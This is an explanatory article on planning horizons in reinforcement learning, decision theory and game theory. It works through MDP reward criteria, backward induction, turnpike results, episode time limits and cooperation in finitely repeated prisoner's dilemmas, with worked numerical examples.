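# Planning horizon length and the long-run conduct of goal-directed agents

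## What a planning horizon is

An agent's planning horizon is the span of future time whose outcomes affect its present choice. Someone who judges every investment by next year's profit has a horizon of one year. The idea is used in decision theory, economics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Two agents with the same goal, information and skill can behave very differently if one has a longer horizon.

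### Agents, rewards and policies

Researchers usually study such questions in a Markov decision process, or MDP. The model has four parts: states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning methods, illustrates the model with an office robot that delivers mail, fetches coffee and tidies a laboratory. The state records where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is carrying any. The actions include moving clockwise and picking up the mail. The transition probabilities also include the 0.2 probability that new mail arrives at each step, whatever the robot does.

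"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. Whether this holds depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. For example, if the robot must tidy up soon after nine o'clock, the state has to include the time of day.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation. It is stationary if it does not depend on the step number. "If mail is waiting here, pick it up" is stationary, but adding "unless this is the last step" makes it non-stationary. Boutilier and colleagues note that when the agent can see the full state and its rewards add up, the best action depends only on the current state and the step number. Whether the step number matters depends on the kind of horizon.

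Each policy produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, .... Finding the best policy requires a way to turn each stream into a single number. When the rewards depend on chance, the agent compares the expected values of this number, which are averages over the possible streams weighted by their probabilities.

### Three ways of adding up rewards

The simplest criterion is a finite total:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

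Every reward up to step n counts in full and nothing after it counts at all.

A discounted total has no last step, but later rewards weigh less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its full weight. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the infinite sum is finite.

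The average reward, or gain, is the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

as n grows without end. All dates have equal standing here, and for that reason no finite stretch of time makes any difference to the result.

Suppose the mail robot receives 10 at every step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and 0 otherwise. In one six-step run in the survey, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it to the office and hands it over. Leaving aside the cost of actions, the rewards are 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. The finite-horizon total is 20. With γ = 0.9, the last reward shrinks to 5.9 and the discounted total is 15.9. The long-run average depends only on what the robot does in the endless steps that follow these six.

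### A case where the criterion decides

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), gives an example in which each of these criteria favours a different action. The agent makes one choice, at the start. After a delay with no reward, it receives the same reward at every step for ever. The delays in this table follow from the totals in the survey.

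| Action | Steps without reward | Reward at each later step | Total over five steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

With a five-step horizon, only the first action yields any reward. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the second action is narrowly the best. It yields 10 per step forever, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 when the rewards start, and discounting for the delay reduces this to 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59.0. The third action yields 11 per step but starts one step later, so it is worth 0.9⁶ × 110, or about 58.5. Under the average criterion, which ignores the delays, the third action is the best.

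The parameters matter as much as the form of the criterion. With a finite total, the first action is best for horizons of three to five steps, the second for six to fifteen, and the third from seventeen on, with the second and third tied at sixteen. (The survey names the second action as best for 1,000 steps, which looks like a mistake, since on the rewards and delays above the third earns 10,934 and the second 9,950.) With discounting, the first action is best if γ is below about 0.58, the third if γ is above 10/11, and the second in between. Only the average criterion has no parameter to adjust.

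In this example, more patience always moves the agent towards larger and later rewards. In general, however, one can't infer an agent's horizon from its choices. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two simple forks with a left and a right branch. In one, the best branch switches from left to right once, at γ = 0.5. In the other, left is best for very small and very large values of γ, and right is best in the middle.

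As an example of the second pattern, suppose the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 5 three steps later, while the right branch gives 4 after one step. At γ = 0.1, left is worth about 1.0 and right 0.4. At γ = 0.5, right is worth more, 2 to 1.6, and at γ = 0.9, left is worth more again, 4.6 to 3.6. An observer who sees the agent go left therefore cannot tell whether it is very impatient or very patient.

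### Four things called "horizon"

The literature uses the word for at least four quantities, and a claim that holds for one of them may fail for another.

One meaning of "horizon" is how long the agent exists, or how long an episode of its task lasts. Boutilier and colleagues use the word for the number of steps over which one evaluates a course of action, and they distinguish finite, infinite and indefinite cases. In an indefinite-horizon problem, the agent works until it reaches a goal, which takes a finite but unknown number of steps. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes problems in which all episodes have the same length from problems in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, possibly at a random time. Adding the time to the state turns any fixed-length problem into one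 with a terminal state, but the reverse conversion does not work.

In practice the lifespan is often unknown. One reason, given in Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), is that how long people are willing to let a system run often depends on how well it performs. This applies to most software.

The second quantity is how far into the future the agent's objective extends. This is the planning horizon itself, and it can differ from the agent's lifespan. An employee whose bonus depends on this year's figures may stay with the company for another twenty years. A person who writes a will has an objective that extends beyond their own life. Formally, the objective assigns a weight to each date. A finite horizon gives weight 1 to every date up to the last one and 0 to every date after it, and Hutter treats it as one discount sequence among others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement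 Learning* (2016) allows any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum, of which powers of γ are the most common choice.

Search depth is another distinct quantity. A planner that compares sequences of actions has to stop at some depth because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions available per step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and more than a million of ten. Planners usually stop the search early and assign estimated values to the states where it stops. Chess programs do this, and *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* describes it as the common response to limited computing power. If the estimates are good, a planner can use a shallow search to pursue an objective that extends far into the future.

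*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a small test of this. Its planner maximises the discounted rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of the long-term value of where those steps lead. In one simulated task, the planner earned clearly more reward when it planned five steps ahead instead of one, and the safety mechanism overrode the learned policy less often. Increasing the depth from five steps to nine made no difference to the final results. A single environment doesn't establish how much depth is enough elsewhere, but the planner searched a much shorter stretch of the future than its objective covered.

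Search depth matters more when a planner has no estimate of the rewards beyond its last step. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective planning window of a problem as the smallest number of steps a planner must consider to act optimally while ignoring all later rewards. In the three-action example above, with a long episode and no discounting, the window is seventeen steps. A planner that searches fewer steps and has no estimate of later rewards can pick the wrong action, even though its objective covers the whole episode. The same paper shows that some learning algorithm needs at most T²Aᵂ samples, where T is the length of the episode, A the number of actions and W the window. This bound grows exponentially with the window but only with the square of the episode's length.

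Finally, "horizon" may refer to how fast the weights shrink. A discounted objective has no final step, but authors often summarise it by a number of steps, commonly 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Hutter points out that every such number is too small for some task, and that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

Agents can perform poorly when their discounting is out of proportion to the length of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust an optimisation algorithm's settings while it ran. Their performance fell as the problems grew and their 100-step horizon covered less of each episode. The paper conjectures that the short horizon was the cause and that a higher γ would help. Other explanations are possible, since longer episodes may be harder to learn from whatever the horizon.

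A planner may use a different discount factor from the one used to judge its results. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers an agent that plans with a model learned from limited data. Errors in the model can mislead a far-sighted planner, and planning with a lower γ limits the damage by reducing the number of policies that could come out as optimal. The paper reports earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which intermediate values of the planning γ did best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate. Here the agent plans over a short horizon because its model may be wrong, while its objective stays as far-sighted as before.

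METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for them that differs from all of these. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how far ahead the model plans.

### Episode length against planning depth

An episode's length is easy to confuse with a planner's depth because formulas use the letter H for both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two in an appendix to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a study of AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve.

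On the episode-length reading, the agent has H steps in total. The number left falls by one with each step, and the agent's best action in a given state may change as the end approaches. On the planning-depth reading, the task may last longer than H steps, or indefinitely. At every step the agent works out the best plan for the next H steps but carries out only its first action. Because it always plans over the same length, its policy is stationary.

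Their example has one state with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. "Go" gives a larger reward once, and the agent receives nothing after that. Let the reward for "go" be 2 (any value above 1 leads to the same behaviour) and let H be 3.

If H is the length of the episode, the best plan is to stay twice and then go, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Staying three times gives 3, and going at once gives 2. The agent leaves on the last step, when leaving forfeits no later reward.

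If H is the planning depth, the agent finds the same plan at the start and takes the plan's first action, "stay". It is then in the same state and again looks three steps ahead, so it makes the same plan and stays again. It always plans to go two steps later, but never does. At the third step, the agent therefore chooses "go" under the first reading and "stay" under the second, even though the state and H are the same.

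Neither agent has made a mistake by its own standard, and which does better depends on how long the task lasts. If it stops after three steps, the replanning agent earns 3 out of a possible 4. If it continues forever, replanning yields an average of 1 per step, while any stationary policy that gives "go" some chance in the starting state has a long-run average of 0. The replanning agent's behavior also depends on H. With H = 1, it goes immediately because "go" gives the larger reward in the only step it considers.

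To predict what an agent with a three-step horizon will do, one also has to know whether the three steps count down as it acts or move forward with it.

### The stock example

A slightly richer problem lets us compare the kinds of horizon on equal terms. An agent starts with one unit of stock. At each step it either adds one unit to its stock and receives no reward, or collects a reward equal to its stock. Collecting does not use up the stock, the stock has no upper limit, and nothing happens by chance.

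In the MDP for this example, the state is the size of the stock, s. Adding moves the agent from s to s + 1 with reward 0, and collecting leaves it at s with reward s. Starting from s = 1, an agent that adds twice and then collects twice receives 0, 0, 3, 3, while one that only collects receives 1, 1, 1, 1. Each time the agent adds a unit, it gives up one collection now and makes every later collection larger by one, so the value of adding depends on how many later collections count and how much weight each one gets. Later sections solve the example under each kind of horizon.

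## A fixed end date

Suppose an agent knows that its task lasts exactly T steps and wants the largest total reward over those steps. (An uncertain end date is closer to discounting.) The standard way to find the agent's best policy is backward induction, which starts at the last step and works back to the first.

### Backward induction

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 at every step it spends there.

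With one step left, an agent in A should jump, because jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 now but puts the agent in B, where it earns −1 on the last step, for a total of 0. Staying earns nothing now but lets the agent earn 1 by jumping on the last step, so it should stay. The same reasoning holds for any larger number of steps, so the best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one.

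In general, let vₙ(s) be the largest expected total that the agent can get from state s with n steps left, and let v₀(s) = 0 for every state. Then

vₙ(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ reward for a in s + expected value of vₙ₋₁ at the next state ]

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that a policy is optimal for a finite horizon exactly when it always picks an action that attains this maximum for the number of steps left.

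The best action can depend on the number of steps left, through vₙ₋₁, so the best policy can be non-stationary even if the agent's surroundings never change. A policy that is optimal for one end date may be poor for another. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* that in general no policy is optimal for all finite horizons. In the trap problem, an agent that jumps at step 10 does as well as possible if T = 10 but loses 90 if T = 101.

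Backward induction needs one pass over the states for each step of the horizon, so adding one binary digit to the horizon can double the number of passes. There is no general shortcut. Balaji and colleagues proved that finding the best first action is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in binary, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

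### The stock example with T steps

In the stock example, the agent either adds one unit to its stock or collects a reward equal to the stock. This table gives the results of backward induction for short lives and small stocks. Each cell contains the largest total the agent can still collect and the action that achieves it.

| Steps left | Stock 1 | Stock 2 | Stock 3 | Stock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
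| 1 | 1, collect | 2, collect | 3, collect | 4, collect |
| 2 | 2, either | 4, collect | 6, collect | 8, collect |
| 3 | 4, add | 6, either | 9, collect | 12, collect |
| 4 | 6, add | 9, add | 12, either | 16, collect |
| 5 | 9, add | 12, add | 16, add | 20, either |

Suppose the agent has three steps left and a stock of 1. If it adds, it will have a stock of 2 with two steps left, which is worth 4 according to the row above. If it collects, it earns 1 now and still has a stock of 1 with two steps left, which is worth 2, for a total of 3. So the agent should add.

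The pattern in the table follows from a short argument. If a plan collects and then adds, swapping the two steps raises the total by 1, because the agent then collects from a larger stock. The best plan therefore does all its adding first. If the agent has n steps left and stock s, adding k units and then collecting for the rest of its life earns

(s + k)(n − k)

One more addition changes this total by n − s − 2k − 1. For the first addition k is 0, so it raises the total only if n exceeds s + 1. When n equals s + 1, the two actions give the same total.

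An agent that starts with one unit and has 11 steps adds a unit five times, which brings its stock to 6. It then collects 6 on each of the remaining six steps, for a total of 36. Four or six additions would have earned 35. With 101 steps, it adds a unit 50 times and then collects 51 on each of the remaining 51 steps, for a total of 2,601.

The agent stops investing about halfway through its life, however long that life is. If T is ten times as large, the final stretch without investment is also ten times as long. This depends on how the stock grows. If each addition doubled the stock, the agent would keep investing until only two steps were left.

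### The turnpike

In many other problems, a fixed end date only affects a stretch of bounded length. Economists discovered this, now called the turnpike property, when they studied how an economy should build up its capital. The name comes from a comparison that Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow made in 1958. A driver on a long trip will take the turnpike, or motorway, even if getting on and off it adds some distance, but may stay on minor roads for a short trip.

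Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishery. The manager chooses how intensively to fish, and the density of fish rises or falls in response. In their example, the best steady state has a density of 2.75. From any of three starting densities, the optimal plan reaches 2.75 as quickly as it can, stays there, and leaves only near the end. Solving their equations for the final stretch shows that the manager fishes at the maximum rate for about 0.23 units of time, while the density falls to about 1.7. A longer horizon extends the time spent at 2.75 but does not lengthen the final stretch.

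In *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, Trélat and Zuazua (2025) study problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They prove that the optimal path at time t is no further from the steady state than a constant times e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)), where ν is positive and does not depend on T. The first term shrinks over time, and the second becomes noticeable only near the end date T.

These results describe the states that an agent passes through. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, distinguish them from turnpike theorems about strategies, which are more useful here because they establish when an agent with a fixed end date acts like one without. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves a strategy theorem for MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. There is a number K* such that, with more than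 K* steps left, every optimal action is also optimal for the same problem with no end date.

The proof compares two quantities. The first, Δ, is the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best action in the same state, across all states of the endless problem. Δ is greater than zero because there are finitely many states and actions.

The other quantity is the largest gap between the finite-horizon values vₙ and the infinite-horizon values. Each extra step multiplies this gap by at most γ, so beyond some number of steps it stays below Δ/2. Switching from infinite-horizon to finite-horizon values can then lower the best action's value and raise an inferior action's value by less than Δ/2 each. The inferior action's value was at least Δ lower before the switch, so it remains lower.

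K* may still be very large. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives an example in which an agent can take a lump sum now or wait one step and then receive 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, waiting is worth 9. If the lump sum is 8.9, an agent with an end date waits only if it has more than 43 steps left. This threshold rises to 65 for a lump sum of 8.99 and to 87 for 8.999, and it grows without limit as the lump sum approaches 9.

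The loss from the wrong choice shrinks at the same time. An agent that takes 8.999 instead of a stream worth 9 loses only 0.001. More generally, *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that backward induction over longer and longer horizons finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Matching the endless policy exactly can take far longer than coming close to its value.

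The stock example falls outside the theorem because it has no discounting and infinitely many states. If we cap the stock at 6, an agent with more than six steps left adds when the stock is below 6 and collects when it is at 6. In a life of 1,000 steps, the agent adds five times and collects 995 times, whereas without the cap it would add for about half its life.

### Without discounting, and with ties

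Without discounting, the totals may grow without limit as the horizon gets longer, so they may not approach any values for an endless horizon. Piunovskiy looks at vₙ₊₁(s) − vₙ(s), which is what one extra step is worth to an agent starting in s. He requires the gap between its largest and smallest values across states to shrink to zero as n grows, so that an extra step is worth roughly the same wherever the agent starts. Far from the end, the optimal rule for choosing actions is then one that achieves the best long-run average.

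The condition holds if the best average does not depend on the starting state and no policy that achieves that average makes the agent move in a strict cycle. Piunovskiy also shows what can happen when the condition fails, using a counterexample about a random walk that can be read as a series of jobs.

An agent has a fixed number of hours to work and can repeat two kinds of job. One takes two hours and pays 2. The other pays 2.4 and takes either two or three hours, with equal probability. The first job therefore pays 1 per hour, and the second pays 0.96 per hour on average. Any job started before the deadline pays in full, even if it runs over. With four hours left, the agent can do two jobs whether the first takes two hours or three, so it should start with the one that pays 2.4. That job is also the better first choice for every other even number of hours, including a million. The best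 first action can therefore be the job with the lower hourly pay, however far away the deadline is.

This reduces the agent's income only slightly. Once a job has taken three hours, the number of hours left is odd and the agent switches to the other job until its last hour. Its average income still approaches 1 per hour as the deadline gets later.

Even with discounting, ties can make the best first action depend on the exact end date. The theorem guarantees that the agent's early actions are optimal for the endless problem, but it doesn't determine which one the agent takes if there are several such actions. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent has two options. One gives rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the other gives 2/3, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Without an end date, both are worth 4/3. With an end date, the first option is better if the number of steps is even, and the second is better if it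 is odd. This is true however distant the end date is, although the difference in value soon becomes tiny.

### End-game effects

As the end approaches, an agent with a fixed horizon has less and less reason to do anything whose benefits come slowly. It stops investing, as in the stock example, and stops maintaining what it has. A repair that loses the agent 5 now but prevents a loss of 1 at each later step is worth making only if more than five later steps remain.

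Exploration stops for the same reason. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a gambler who has a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines and doesn't know how often each one pays. Settling on an inferior machine too early is worse in a longer game, so the gambler should explore more. They solve the problem by backward induction, with the record of past pulls and payouts as the state.

Two pulls are enough to see the effect. Suppose the gambler knows that one machine pays 1 with probability 0.55, and considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for the other. With one pull left, the gambler should choose the familiar machine, because the unfamiliar one pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, trying the unfamiliar machine first is slightly better. If it pays, the estimate of its probability rises to 2/3 and the gambler uses it again; otherwise the gambler goes back to the familiar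 one. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, while two pulls on the familiar machine yield 1.1.

The agent also becomes indifferent to damage that comes after the end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the task really ends at the finish line, the agent loses nothing by crashing just beyond it, so the best way to drive the last lap may be one that leads to a crash.

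Pardo and colleagues observed something similar with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. They trained it with a limit of 300 time steps and gave it the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, in a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

A known last step can also change how an agent treats other agents, who can no longer respond to what it does then.

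### Terminal values

One remedy is to reward the agent for the state in which it finishes. In backward induction, this terminal value replaces the zeros in v₀. For example, a company's owners might pay a departing manager according to the condition of the machinery as well as the profits.

In the stock example, suppose each unit left at the end is worth c. An agent that adds k units and then collects now earns

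(s + k)(n − k) + c(s + k) = (s + k)(n − k + c)

A terminal value of c per unit therefore has the same effect as c more steps of collecting. Adding is worthwhile if n + c exceeds s + 1. With T = 11 and c = 4, the agent adds seven times instead of five, collects 8 four times, and finishes with a stock worth another 32. It still stops adding before the end, but later. A terminal value that is too high makes the agent neglect the present instead of the future. If c is above 11, the agent adds at every step and never collects anything.

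The right terminal value removes the end-game effect entirely, at least in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions. If v₀ equals the value of each state in the endless problem, backward induction returns the same values at every step, and the agent's actions are optimal for the endless problem right up to the end. However, finding those values amounts to solving the endless problem.

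In practice people estimate the terminal value. Errors in the estimate matter most near the end, since each step further back multiplies their effect by at most γ. If every state has a single best action under an infinite horizon, the early actions are the same for any terminal value when the finite horizon is long enough. The length needed grows with the error. By the argument in the turnpike proof, an error ten times as large may require about 22 more steps when γ = 0.9. Close to the end, a poor estimate can lead the agent towards states that the estimate overvalues.

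### Learners that don't know the time left

So far the agent has known how many steps remain, but in reinforcement learning it often doesn't. Researchers routinely cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps, and Pardo and colleagues found that the field had largely overlooked how this affects an agent that can't tell how much time is left.

Such a learner can't distinguish two situations that differ only in the time left, so episodes seem to end at random. The apparent risk of an episode ending in a given state depends on the learner's own behaviour. If it stays in its starting state throughout, one in T of its steps there ends the episode, but if it always leaves immediately, none do. In the trap problem above, the learner cannot find the best plan because that plan requires different actions in the same state. The best it can do is stay in A forever and earn nothing.

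Their grid-world experiment shows a subtler problem. The agent gets 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching another, each move costs 1, and an episode lasts three steps. A learner without a clock always heads for the nearest goal, even when it is too far away to reach in time, whereas a learner with a clock stays where it is in those cases. The learner without a clock goes wrong because, during training, the high value of squares near the goals spreads to squares from which the goals are out of reach. The best policy in this grid does not need a clock, since all episodes have the same length, so the harm comes entirely from errors in learning.

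Adding the remaining time to the input improved the performance and stability of a standard algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks. The difference was clearest without discounting, where the version that lacked this input often failed badly. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that learners often do reasonably well without being given the remaining time. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or something they observe, such as the distance covered, may indicate how much time has passed.

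Telling the agent the time is the right remedy only if the end is real. Often the time limit exists only for convenience in training, and researchers want a policy that keeps working beyond it. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the agent's estimate of the last state's value whenever the time limit ends an episode. This estimate acts as a terminal value that the agent learns during training, so the method depends on how accurate it is. In the grid, the agent trained this way headed for the more rewarding goal from every position. A Hopper robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

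Gymnasium, a later software library from Towers and colleagues, separates "termination", where the state ends the task and the value afterwards is zero, from "truncation", where time has run out and the learner should estimate the value afterwards. Its predecessor did not clearly separate the two. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast training routines, follows the same convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field, because a false zero at the time limit distorts the learner's estimates for the steps around it.

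Another option is to run the simulation past the limit and count the extra rewards. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how many extra steps are needed to keep the error in the learner's values below a chosen tolerance. If γ = 0.99 and no reward is larger than 1, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

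## A known last round in dealings with other agents

A distant end date often changes only the last stretch of a single agent's conduct. But when two agents deal with each other repeatedly, a known last round can change what both do from the first round on.

### How cooperation unravels

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each wants as many points as possible for itself. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

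| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now can expect the other to defect later. This incentive disappears if both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because no rounds follow it. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points, instead of the 30 each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

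This is backward induction with two agents, and it has three premises. Both players know which round is the last. Both are rational, which here means each always picks the action with the largest expected total payoff for itself. These facts are common knowledge, meaning each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The longer the game, the more the argument relies on the common-knowledge premise. In the last round of a ten-round game, a rational player defects without knowing anything about the other. In round nine, it must also know that the other is rational, or it might hope to win the other's cooperation in round ten. In round eight, it must also know that the other knows that it is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so a ten-round game needs nine layers and a hundred-round game needs ninety-nine.

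### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a case in which few people would act on this reasoning. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns 0.

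In the last of the 20 towns, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival enters. A price war in town 19 would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. Intuitively, it seems better to fight the first few rivals. If price wars in two towns persuaded the next 15 rivals to stay out, and the chain then shared the last three markets, it would earn 81.

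Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but wrote that he would fight early entrants if he were the chain store. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, also applies the name "chainstore paradox" to the prisoner's dilemma, because repetition is unimportant in both games.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about what the second rival should believe after seeing a price war in the first town. According to the induction, a rational chain never starts one. The argument holds only if the rival still believes that the chain is rational and will share the next market. A rival who takes the price war as evidence of a different kind of opponent may well stay out.

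### Slight doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) built this kind of doubt into the game in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, one player may be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how little doubt is needed. Suppose a player believes that the other player will play tit-for-tat with probability p and will otherwise defect in every round. The player compares defecting in all n rounds with a policy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on.

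Against a constant defector, grim trigger costs 1 point, in the first round. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 3n points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + (n − 1), so the gain is 2n − 4. Grim trigger is therefore better if

p(2n − 4) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2n − 3)

With ten rounds, a probability of about 6% is enough to make grim trigger better, and with a hundred rounds about 0.5% is enough. With three rounds the probability must be more than a third, and with two rounds no amount of doubt makes grim trigger better.

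The doubt also changes how the doubted player behaves. If that player is in fact an ordinary rational one, a single defection would reveal this, and both players would then defect for the rest of the game. It therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat for a while. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, a 1993 textbook chapter, explains that the unusual players have little direct influence and matter because others imitate them. Two rational players can thus cooperate for most of a long game, even if neither is committed to anything.

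Near the end, players have few rounds left in which to benefit from a good reputation, and cooperation breaks down. Kreps and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game, so the end date affects only a final stretch, as in the turnpike results for single agents. But the kind of doubt also matters, because a player who suspects that the other will cooperate no matter what has good reason to defect.

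Cooperation can also survive if players are content to come close to the largest possible total. Radner made this proposal in 1986, and Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe it in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If two players both use grim trigger for a hundred rounds, each earns 300 points. The best either could do against the other is to defect only in the last round, for 302. A player who is content to come within 1% of the maximum has no reason to change strategy.

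### An uncertain end

The remaining premise is that both players know which round is the last. If the game instead continues after every round with probability δ, the induction has no last round to start from, and the future looks the same from every round. δ then acts like a discount factor.

If both players use grim trigger, each expects to earn 3 points per round for as long as the game lasts:

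3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is stable if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. In general,

δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)

where the temptation is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), the reward is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), and the punishment is the payoff for mutual defection (1). Harsher threats can't lower this threshold, because a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting.

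If the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. If the chance is 75%, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. The two are worth the same at 50%, when the game lasts two rounds on average. Two rational players can therefore sustain cooperation in a game that short if its end is uncertain, but not in one they know will last exactly a thousand rounds.

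The condition shows only that cooperation is possible. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium whatever the value of δ, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. The textbook chapter on repeated games therefore does not accept uncertain end dates as a satisfactory escape from the chain-store paradox.

### Experiments with people

Embrey and colleagues tested backward induction on students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 matches of four or eight rounds, changing partners after each match, and always knew the number of rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a player who defected against a cooperator received 63 and the cooperator 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

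The third column below gives the probability of meeting a reciprocating partner at which grim trigger does as well as constant defection. The calculation uses these payoffs and the method from the reputation example. The other columns give the share of participants who cooperated.

| Version | Rounds | Probability needed | Round 1, matches 1–15 | Round 1, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
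|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

If all three premises held, nobody would cooperate at all. Only the last round comes close to that.

A common explanation for why people cooperate more in longer games is that they can't reason back through many rounds from the last one. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing an eight-round game with a four-round game whose payoffs were more favorable to cooperation. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating was worthwhile in both games at the same minimum probability that the other player would reciprocate, but the eight-round game took twice as many steps of reasoning. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. A longer horizon seems to encourage cooperation mainly because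 it gives players more rounds in which to benefit from it.

With experience, play moved slowly toward the backward-induction outcome. Participants increasingly used threshold strategies, cooperating up to a chosen round and then defecting for good. In the easy eight-round game, 57% of play fitted this pattern in the first match and 89% in the last. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round six is to defect from round five, which gives the partner a reason to start in round four. When players cooperated at first, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved earlier by about one round for every ten matches.

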